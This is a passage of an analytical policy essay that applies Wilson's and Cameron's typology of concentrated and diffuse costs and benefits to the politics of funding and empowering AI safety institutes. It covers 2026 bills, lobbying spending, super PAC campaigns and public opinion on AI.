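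DeLong reports that Peter Schuck, another reviewer of Wilson's 1980 book, objected by asking what happens in the common situation where no one knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Wilson's definition partly answers this, because people can hold firm views about who will bear the costs without knowing, and will act on those views. Where people have no views yet, it is better to leave the cell empty than to fill it with the analyst's own forecast.

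The fifth step is to identify which parties can turn an interest into political pressure. Cameron calls a group politically organised if it understands its interests, can express them as a practical programme, can act together to pursue it, and can reward politicians who help or punish those who do not. The National Rifle Association, the American gun owners' lobby, meets all four conditions. It has a clear aim, leaders who can coordinate manufacturers and a mass membership, money for friendly candidates, and voters it can turn against unfriendly ones. Congress has repeatedly rejected wider background checks on buyers at gun shows, although about 80% of Americans favour them.

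The Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 were energetic but failed the second condition. Some drafted programmes of financial reform, but others held that making feasible demands would only legitimise the system they opposed. Future victims of gun violence fail the first condition because they do not know that they will be victims. Most people whom a safety agency protects are in the same position.

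An unorganised public can still have power. Cameron adds that politicians may look after it if they expect it to become angry and blame them at the next election. It therefore helps to note whether voters could trace a bad result to a particular decision, as they could if a legislature closed the boiler laboratory a month before a well-publicised poisoning.

### The written result

For the boiler laboratory, the record might read as follows. *Decision: to set up the laboratory on manufacturers' fees, as proposed in March. Cell: entrepreneurial politics. Evidence: all four manufacturers have objected and hired lobbyists, and no household group has taken a position. Change to interest-group politics if a consumer association puts permanent staff on the issue, or if the testing company starts to lobby. Change to majoritarian politics if buyers come to believe that they are paying the fees.*

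The last two sentences of that record are the most useful because they show a later reader what to look for and make it harder for the author to keep the label after the facts have changed. The author should write them before looking for further evidence, since it is tempting to set conditions just beyond what has already happened.

### Concentrated or organised?

Steps 3 and 5 can give different answers. People with a rare disease have an enormous stake in a treatment, but for a long time few of them were organised. Drug companies had no commercial reason to develop medicines for so few patients. Representative Henry Waxman and others helped the patients organise, and Congress then passed legislation to support drugs for rare diseases. Judged by their stakes alone, the patients were always a concentrated beneficiary, but before they organised, hardly anyone conducted client politics on their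 behalf.

Cameron objects to starting with the spread of costs and benefits, as Wilson's table does. He argues that this spread is "highly malleable" and reflects the politics that produced the programme, so it is not an independent cause of the politics. President Franklin Roosevelt, for example, insisted on paying for Social Security through a tax on wages. He explained in 1941 that contributors would then feel they had a right to their pensions, so "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. A skilful trade negotiator can likewise include enough gains for exporters in a bill to set them against the firms that will lose protection. In both cases someone chose the distribution of costs and benefits with the later fight in mind, so the distribution is partly a result of the politics it is supposed to explain.

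He therefore replaces "concentrated" with "organised" and keeps the names of the four cells. Client politics then means that only a policy's supporters are organised, entrepreneurial politics that only its opponents are, and so on.

This makes the classification easier to check. Organisations have offices, staff and lobbyists, and many appear in public registers, so an analyst can look up who is present on an issue without putting a monetary value on anyone's safety. Cameron counts 13,776 organised interests in a 2006 directory of Washington representatives, about twice as many as in 1981. Corporations, trade associations and professional associations made up 52% of them, and public interest groups 4%.

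But politics shapes organisation too. Cameron himself reports that the number of organised interests grew hugely in the 1970s in response to the expansion of government programmes between 1965 and 1972. Roosevelt's wage tax helped create the group that now defends Social Security. If the spread of costs and benefits can't be the starting point because earlier politics shaped it, the same objection applies to organisation.

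Stakes can also be estimated before anyone has mobilised, so they give a reason to expect that a quiet group will become active or that a noisy one will fade. A register of lobbyists shows only who has mobilised so far. Cameron himself calls political organisation a "rather vague notion". He defines an organised group partly by its ability to reward and punish politicians, which makes his "golden rule" that American politics responds to organised groups close to true by definition.

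It seems best to record both versions, one based on the size of each party's stake and the other on whether the party is organised. The two agree when a party has a large stake and is organised. When a party has a large stake but is not organised, as with the patients, an entrepreneur can use the mismatch to see where to look for allies. A party that is organised despite small individual stakes, such as a large membership association, probably has some other way of holding its members together, which is worth identifying.

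### How classifications go wrong

A common mistake is to choose the description that puts the agency in the cell you want. Wilson treated pollution control as entrepreneurial politics, because industry pays and everyone breathes the air. Cameron files environmental protection under interest-group politics, because organised environmentalists fight the polluting firms. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a campaigner who wants a heroic story can pick Wilson's, and a firm that wants to look like one interest among many can pick Cameron's. Cameron also concedes that trade policy fits several boxes, and that the politics of rare-disease drugs began in either of two cells, depending on how one counts the drug companies. Writing out the rival description helps guard against this mistake. If the cell changes, the disagreement is probably about who the parties are, and more evidence on steps 2 and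 5 might settle it.

Another mistake is to classify after seeing the outcome. Cameron presents the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many loopholes and cut tax rates, as a "spectacular example" of entrepreneurial politics. He later attributes its success to its designers, who turned the issue into interest-group politics by giving taxpayers who gained from lower rates a reason to oppose the firms that lost their loopholes. He then suggests that many apparent successes of entrepreneurial politics perhaps belong under interest-group politics. If every proposal that passes moves to another cell, the claim that entrepreneurial proposals usually fail can never be wrong. The analyst therefore has to date and fix the classification before the vote and record any later change of cell as a separate event.

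An agency with several tasks should be classified one task at a time. *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) divides the control of any risk into three parts: setting a standard, gathering information about whether people meet it, and changing their behaviour if they do not. Different forces can act on each part. European rules set very strict limits on pesticides in drinking water, in line with public opinion, but for years before the water industry was privatised, the government did not enforce those limits in England and Wales because it wanted to avoid the cost. A single label for "water regulation" would have hidden this difference. An AI safety institute that tests models, writes guidance and does research may face different supporters and opponents in each task, so each task should have its own row.

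### Tests of the typology

The book by Hood and his co-authors is also one of the more systematic attempts to test whether organised interests explain how governments control risks. They wanted to know why British policy was so uneven. For example, the government limited pesticides in drinking water to minute levels but only recommended exposure limits for radon, a radioactive gas that might cause 2,000 deaths from lung cancer a year.

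The researchers compared nine British systems of regulation, listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). Two dealt with radon (at home and at work), two with benzene (in the open air and at work) and two with pesticides (in food and in drinking water). The others covered dangerous dogs, convicted paedophiles after release, and traffic on local roads. For each, they recorded the type of risk, public attitudes and the organised interests involved. They then compared these with the size of the regulation, its structure, and the habits of the people who ran it.

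The authors' summary in the Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation's *Risk&Regulation* (2001) assesses three explanations. The first is that governments step in only where people cannot easily learn about a risk or avoid it, and cannot get redress through markets or the courts. This explained some of the variety, but the state did more than it predicts in some cases and less in others. The second is public opinion, which mattered most when officials were setting standards, although ministers paid more attention to newspaper front pages than to careful surveys.

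The third explanation, organised groups, is the closest to Wilson's, and it fitted some cases well. Environmental groups and public opinion both supported European air quality rules, but the transport lobby delayed their implementation by several years. Organised groups could also defeat a popular campaign. Police and probation officers had pressed for the 1997 register of paedophiles. Three years later, they and human rights campaigners kept the register confidential despite an aggressive press and angry local residents.

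These cases support Wilson's general idea that organised parties can outlast a burst of public concern, and suggest that a diffuse public may win the standard and then lose on enforcement. They also show that enforcement can weaken without pressure from a lobby, which his table leaves out. After briefly enforcing the unpopular Dangerous Dogs Act, constables went back to the traditional view that every dog is allowed one free bite, partly to keep the public's goodwill and partly to avoid injury. With only nine cases and several possible causes in each, the comparison is better for identifying such mechanisms than for measuring how often any one of them decides the result.

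*Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), an earlier article by the same team and two colleagues, tested the first explanation more precisely. It covered four of the risks: radon in homes, dangerous dogs, pesticide residues in food and water, and benzene in the air. For each, it compared what the state did with what it would have done if it had intervened only as far as necessary to correct failures of markets and civil law. Only the regulation of dogs fitted, and not completely. The article then examined whether public opinion and "client politics" could explain the differences. Both seemed to matter, and in some cases they pulled in opposite directions. The article uses "client politics" to mean the influence of the best-organised groups, which is closer to Cameron's meaning than to Wilson's, so it cannot show that concentrated benefits in particular were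 responsible.

American evidence on entrepreneurial politics comes partly from cases where it succeeded. Olson's argument about collective action implies that lawmakers will neglect citizens who want clean air, a prediction the political scientist Melnick explains in an essay. *Public Interest Regulation* (Croley 2000) examines three federal agency decisions that seemed to contradict this or similar predictions: the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on ozone and fine particles, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on tobacco, and the Comptroller of the Currency's rules on national banks.

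Croley begins from the usual account of how special interests get their way. Groups give legislators money and votes, legislators use budgets and oversight to control agencies, and agencies issue the rules the groups want. He points out that votes and campaign money are of no use to an agency itself, so the groups' influence depends on Congress controlling it. If Congress cannot do so closely, officials with their own view of the public good may be able to act on it. Croley therefore gives more weight to officials' beliefs, the procedures an agency must follow and the legal setting in which it works. He chose his three cases because interest-group theory seemed unable to explain them, so they show that diffuse interests can win and how that may happen, but not how often it does.

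Measuring how often each kind of politics leads to success would take a large sample of proposals, chosen without regard to their outcomes and classified before anyone looked at the results. Paul Burstein did part of this in a 2014 book that Cameron describes. He drew a random sample of proposals before the US Congress of 1989–90, measured public opinion and public advocacy on each one, and tracked what happened to it. Most of the proposals failed, many had attracted no visible advocacy, and no single tactic predicted success well. But he relied on newspapers and similar accounts, which miss quiet lobbying, and he did not record which side was organised, which Cameron says would have been difficult.

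As a result, the table does not give probabilities. Cameron's chart gives a new proposal the best chance under client politics, the next best under interest-group politics, and much lower chances under entrepreneurial and majoritarian politics. But he labels the chart as conceptual, puts no numbers on the vertical axis, and says he cannot tell which of the last two does better.

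## Who pays for an AI safety institute and who gains

Who pays for an institute depends on its powers. A laboratory that companies are free to ignore costs them little, while an authority that can hold back their products could cost them a great deal. Three designs cover most of what governments have tried or proposed for frontier AI:

- A *voluntary tester* examines the models that developers choose to submit, at public expense.
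- A *reporting body* receives safety plans, incident reports and sometimes audits that the law requires from developers, but it does not approve their releases.
- A *release regulator* must approve a model before the developer can release it.

For each design, the decision to classify is whether to have such a body as of December 2026, compared with having none.

### The cost to taxpayers

The US institute receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, or about three cents for each of roughly 340 million residents. The British institute's parent department, DSIT, plans to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to its *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030*. For a population of about 70 million, £60 million is about 86p each, nearly forty times the American figure.

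Neither amount would persuade a taxpayer to write to a legislator, and nor would a much larger one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the bill would have raised the US institute's funding to $100 million a year, which is 29 cents per resident. The public cost is diffuse under all three designs if general taxation pays for the institute.

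### The costs to developers

Testing takes up developers' staff time because engineers have to set up access, answer questions and fix the faults that testers find. Giving testers access also risks leaking an unreleased model, which is a valuable secret. Developers can limit both the work and the risk when testing is voluntary, as they did when they refused to give British officials their models' weights.

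Disclosure is harder to limit once the law requires it. The Obernolte-Trahan legislation would make developers open their records to outside auditors. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that this could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* in the Washington Examiner.

Delay is probably the largest burden. An early draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The final order only asked companies to submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release, as The Next Web reported. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

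The condition *p* × *b* > *c* shows how much the design matters. A developer with $5 billion in annual revenue could spend $200,000 on lobbyists to raise its chance of defeating a proposal by 5 percentage points. Having ten engineers help testers for a month would cost it about $400,000. A 30-day wait would cost about $40 million if the firm lost a tenth of its revenue while holding the model back. All the figures in the table are invented.

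| Proposal | Yearly cost to the developer (*b*) | *p* × *b* | Worth $200,000 in lobbying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tester | $400,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Reporting body, where no similar law exists | $8 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| Reporting body, where another law already requires most of the work | $2 million | $100,000 | No |
| Release regulator, with one 30-day wait | $40 million | $2 million | Yes |

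The two rows for a reporting body differ only in their starting point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among governments that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, written plans for finding and limiting the dangers of their models. A developer that already publishes one for California would pay little more to send the same document to Washington. The estimate for delay also depends on its assumptions. If every rival had to wait, customers could not leave for a newer model and the loss would be smaller, but a foreign rival might not have to wait.

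### How the duties add up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires frameworks, but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires developers to wait for approval.

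Three federal proposals go further, though none is law.

| Proposal | Main duties for developers | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frameworks, incident reports and outside assessment | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government safety standards, government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
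| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evaluation by independent organisations | Approval required before every release of an advanced model |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The July version placed more duties on larger developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Any company that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report serious incidents and publish an account of each new model's capabilities and risks. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and had revenues above $50 million, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit.

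The top tier covered companies with at least $10 billion in such spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a licensed private assessor that could see their unredacted records at any time. Breaking the reporting or assessment rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

The July bill also gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Violations could cost $10 million a day. The power would cost most developers nothing in most years, but a suspended developer could lose an enormous amount. A developer's expected cost therefore depends on how likely it thinks an order is, and firms with different safety records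 may estimate that likelihood differently.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals as they stood on 4 December. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing regime.

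Hashim and his colleagues nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, and officials could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. This could cost a developer more than waiting for a licence, because it would affect research as well as sales. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. Its sponsors emphasise due process and describe the emergency power as "targeted", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

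The burden a release regulator places on developers also depends on its staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) pointed out that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that the agency can keep pace with new models. An agency with too few testers would have to approve models with little examination or keep developers waiting. Developers could therefore oppose a licensing law but still want the agency to be well funded once the law passed.

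### What the public gains

The public gains a lower risk of serious harm. This benefit is hard to value, but a break-even calculation gives some idea of its scale. The July FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the US institute reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by one percentage point, it would save an expected $10 million a year, equal to its entire budget. To break even, the British institute would need to reduce the yearly chance of a £1 billion incident by six percentage points, or help prevent larger incidents.

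Nobody has measured how much testing reduces risk. Testing lowers risk only if someone acts on the results, and under a voluntary design the developer decides whether to act. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organisations in telling senators that the companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". An institute with more powers could bring larger benefits and larger costs.

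At the break-even point, each American gains three cents a year, which is as easy to overlook as the tax that pays for the institute. People in other countries also benefit when the US institute finds a fault in a model they use, but they cannot vote for the politicians who fund it.

### What developers gain

Developers get expert testing without paying the testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report lists working with top AI companies to improve their safety and security as one of its main tasks. Some of that help would be hard to buy because it draws on classified knowledge.

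OpenAI has given £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a British institute programme that funds research into making AI act as intended. Microsoft has contributed too, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This suggests that developers value the institute's work, but a contribution of this size may also be a cheap way to earn goodwill. ABC News reported that OpenAI also asked American policymakers to give the US institute more money, which is better evidence because OpenAI was asking taxpayers to pay for something it would use itself.

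Government testing can also reassure customers. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, senators argued that a statutory framework would let companies and their customers "understand the rules of the road". They also said clear standards would preserve incentives to build and use trusted American models. But an institute that follows the British founding paper in refusing to call any system safe gives developers less to advertise.

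The most valuable benefit offered in 2026 may have been *pre-emption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would have both written the US institute into law and provided three years of pre-emption. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that it would have displaced state rules on how developers train, evaluate and release frontier models. States could still have enforced consumer protection and other general laws. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought the clause could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

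Developers would still have faced some regulation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft required those with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and hire licensed auditors. Pre-emption would have spared developers the work of satisfying several states at once and, probably more important, protected them for three years against stricter laws that states had not yet written. Few people outside the industry would gain directly from that protection, so it is a concentrated benefit.

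Those who preferred state regulation saw pre-emption as a drawback. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Nextgov that the draft would turn the existing floor under state AI rules into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's safety framework the best federal one yet proposed, but judged the draft harmful on balance because of its broad pre-emption.

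The July FRONTIER Act narrowed its pre-emption clause to new state rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September Senate draft paired pre-emption with a much stronger power, to block unsafe models. By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, which may mean that his support depended partly on pre-emption, although Trahan says the two of them are still talking.

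### The case for each cell

The common view that frontier AI oversight is entrepreneurial politics is most convincing for a release regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so few companies would bear the direct burden. Each could lose tens of millions of dollars from a single delay, while the public would gain an invisible reduction in risk. Industry's resistance to a 90-day review suggests that developers expect to bear the cost.

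The entrepreneurial reading still seems stronger because a few weeks' wait for a new model does most users little harm, but the best argument against it is that users do have to wait. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this to the public as "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If people came to see slower access or higher prices as a burden on themselves, the politics would become majoritarian, as with exhaust equipment on cars.

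A release regulator could also become a client agency after its founding and keep newcomers out, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for the established airlines. Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, warned that the first firms in a new industry may lobby for standards that favour their own technology, which makes it harder for later firms to try a different approach. The size thresholds in the July FRONTIER Act would reduce this danger by placing the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

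A reporting body also fits entrepreneurial politics, though less clearly. Its costs fall on the same few companies, but they are smaller, and the state laws have already imposed many of them. If the same bill pre-empts state laws, developers gain as well as pay. Whether they gain overall depends on what they think the states would otherwise do. Developers that expect strict new laws in many states may prefer federal reporting, which would support classifying it as client politics, while those that expect no more state laws have little reason to accept new duties.

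Licensed auditors are also concentrated beneficiaries, like the testing company in the boiler example. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both create demand for their services, and under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would hire them. If the auditors began to fight for these laws, the situation would move closer to interest-group politics. The July bill would also require annual reports to Congress on whether the auditors were independent of the AI industry.

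The entrepreneurial reading is weakest for a voluntary tester, because developers can refuse to take part and those who do take part bear small costs. But Wilson's scheme depends on the costs people expect, so a tester whose present costs are trivial could still count as entrepreneurial if developers fear it will grow into a regulator. They have some reason to fear this, since several of the 2026 proposals would give new powers to the US institute or its parent department. However, OpenAI has asked for more money for the US institute, which it would be unlikely to do if it mainly feared what the institute might become.

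This leaves the majoritarian and client readings. On the majoritarian reading, a voluntary tester resembles a very small defence budget, because everyone pays a few cents and everyone is a little safer. Its published research is also useful to people who have never dealt with a frontier developer. On the client reading, everyone else pays for a service that benefits each developer far more than each resident. A resident may gain a few cents' worth of safety, while a developer receives specialist testing, more trust from customers and perhaps an argument against stricter regulation.

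An institute fits the majoritarian reading better when it publishes its findings and its work leads to safer models, and the client reading better when only the developer sees the results and can ignore them. An analyst choosing between these readings would want to know how many faults developers repaired because of government testing, and what they would have paid a private company to find the same faults.

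### Which design the real institutes match

The British institute tests models on a voluntary basis. DSIT reports that the institute has access agreements with the major frontier developers, and the institute describes itself as a research organisation. It also pays for research that anyone can use, which supports the majoritarian reading.

The US institute has the same design on paper, but US AI developers face pressure from elsewhere in the government. The June executive order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, removing them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to licensing that is "voluntary"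 in name only.

The argument is persuasive about what developers probably believe, since a company that has seen a rival lose access to its market may not feel free to refuse a request. It is less persuasive about the institute, which has no legal power to approve a release. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

These are therefore two decisions and need separate classifications. The administration's practice of clearing launches resembles the work of a release regulator and imposes concentrated costs, so it is closest to entrepreneurial politics. Hashim and his colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect put this practice into law.

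The US institute is funded to do voluntary testing, like others in this group, but it is harder than in Britain to tell whether the decision to fund it is majoritarian or client politics. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the institute had stopped publishing its research, so the public now learns less from the tests it pays for, while developers may still receive the results.

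## Who is organised for and against AI oversight

A party with a large stake affects politics only if it can turn that stake into pressure. In the United States, lobbying disclosures and campaign filings make it fairly easy to check who is applying pressure. By late 2026 the AI industry was spending heavily but disagreed about regulation, and a frontier developer was one of the main backers of the campaign for stricter rules.

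### Developers and investors

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly spent time in Washington a few years ago, but in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Older technology companies were already well established in Washington. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, also a record, and that Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

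The table gives federal lobbying for April to June 2026, from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

| Company | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The oversight group put their total at $7.5 million, but it seems to count more spending than Issue One does, so the two sets of figures should not be combined.

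These totals show that a company is organised but not what it is asking for, because they cover every subject on which it lobbies. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, worked on export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

OpenAI's requests have changed. In a March 2025 submission on the government's AI plans, it argued that people who use its tools or build products with them should be free to direct those tools as they see fit, in exchange for following "clear, common-sense technical standards". In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Congress to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing of AI models. The company wanted the department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. Altman also opposed any requirement for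 government approval before release, as Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported.

The same week, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the US institute the main federal body for frontier AI safety. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), this put the company at odds with the White House, which had just assigned the National Security Agency to evaluate risks.

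By September, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request went well beyond voluntary testing, but it does not necessarily contradict what Altman had said in June, because a developer could pass such a gate without a government licence.

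One explanation for this is that large companies benefit from rules they help to write. Carney's (2026) opinion column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* argues that big business has no need to capture AI regulation because it is "the father of the regulations". This client-politics reading would be convincing if the rules mainly burdened smaller rivals, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act placed its heaviest duties on the largest firms. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wants one national set of rules to replace several state ones. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that building on the existing state laws would make a single national regime easier to establish.

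### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

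Leading the Future followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a very large fund to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The donors include Anthropic, so not all of this money was meant to prevent regulation.

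The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together they spent $23 million, nearly 30% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent across 68 congressional races. Bores came second, so Leading the Future could claim to have beaten an author of the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

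After that the networks became more cautious. A few days before the November election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

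A high success rate would not have shown that the money worked either. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, said it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, its candidates won all 74 contests in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the network's influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that its losses have reduced that fear. The same may now be true of the AI networks. But state legislators who are considering an AI bill may still remember that Bores faced an $8 million campaign against him because he sponsored one.

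### Safety groups, labour and the states

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since Public First outspent its rival in the Bores race. However, much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, which would itself be subject to oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

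A much broader group has also supported the US institute, mostly by writing letters. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fully fund the AI work of NIST, the institute's parent agency (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). More than 90 groups eventually supported NIST's budget request for that year, including OpenAI, the data company Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

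In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked the House to maintain and preferably raise the funding of NIST and the US institute. The signatories included safety groups, universities, a software trade association and smaller AI companies. No frontier developer signed, although OpenAI made a similar request six weeks later.

The letters may have helped to protect the institute's budget, but it stayed at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. Signing a letter takes little effort, so the letters show that many groups approve of the institute, but not that any of them would devote staff or money to saving it.

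No trade union signed the April letter. Unions have an obvious interest in AI because it may affect employment, but testing models for dangerous abilities does little to protect jobs. A union may therefore be an organised party in a dispute over automation and have no position on the institute. Their absence from one letter is weak evidence either way, and an analyst should also look for union testimony on the bills themselves.

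State governments have more direct power than any advocacy group because they can legislate. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry committees' aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. State legislators are organised, speak for voters and lose authority if a federal law overrides theirs, so they are a concentrated interest on the side of oversight in a fight over pre-emption. They have less reason to get involved in a bill that leaves state laws alone.

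### What the public says and what it acts on

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% had fears or concerns about AI's growth. In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed building AI data centres in their area.

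The wording of these questions limits their use, because someone can think that AI is moving too fast and also that the government would make matters worse. A question on regulation in general would be more useful, but it still would not show whether people want a body that tests models or one that can block them, or whether they care enough to choose a candidate on that basis.

People do seem to care enough about data centres to vote on them. On 3 November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) adds that anger about data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. The condition *p* × *b* > *c* helps to explain why people act on this issue. A nearby data centre may affect a household's electricity bill and water supply, so *b* is large. Few enough people vote in a local ballot for *p* to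 be noticeable, and *c* is small because marking one more box takes almost no effort for someone who is already voting.

Model testing has only a small benefit for each person, and nobody can vote on it directly. Elections could still bring it some support, because members of Congress who won by attacking data centres may be willing to back other limits on AI companies. That would give the institute some allies, but their voters did not ask for model testing and might not notice if those members stopped supporting it.

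### The race against a young industry

Callander, a Stanford political economist, explains why regulators may have only a limited time to act. When a technology is new, policymakers do not know which rules it needs. They learn mostly by seeing it in use, which requires the industry to grow. But as the industry grows, it gains political power, and it may be able to block the right rule by the time policymakers know what it is.

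Two thresholds make the logic clearer, although Callander does not use these symbols. Let *L* be the size at which the industry's harms become clear enough for policymakers to choose a good rule, and *P* the size at which the industry can stop them. Policymakers win the race only if

**L < P**

Slower growth delays both thresholds but doesn't change which comes first. To improve their chances, policymakers need to either learn more while the industry is small or make it harder for a large industry to gain political power.

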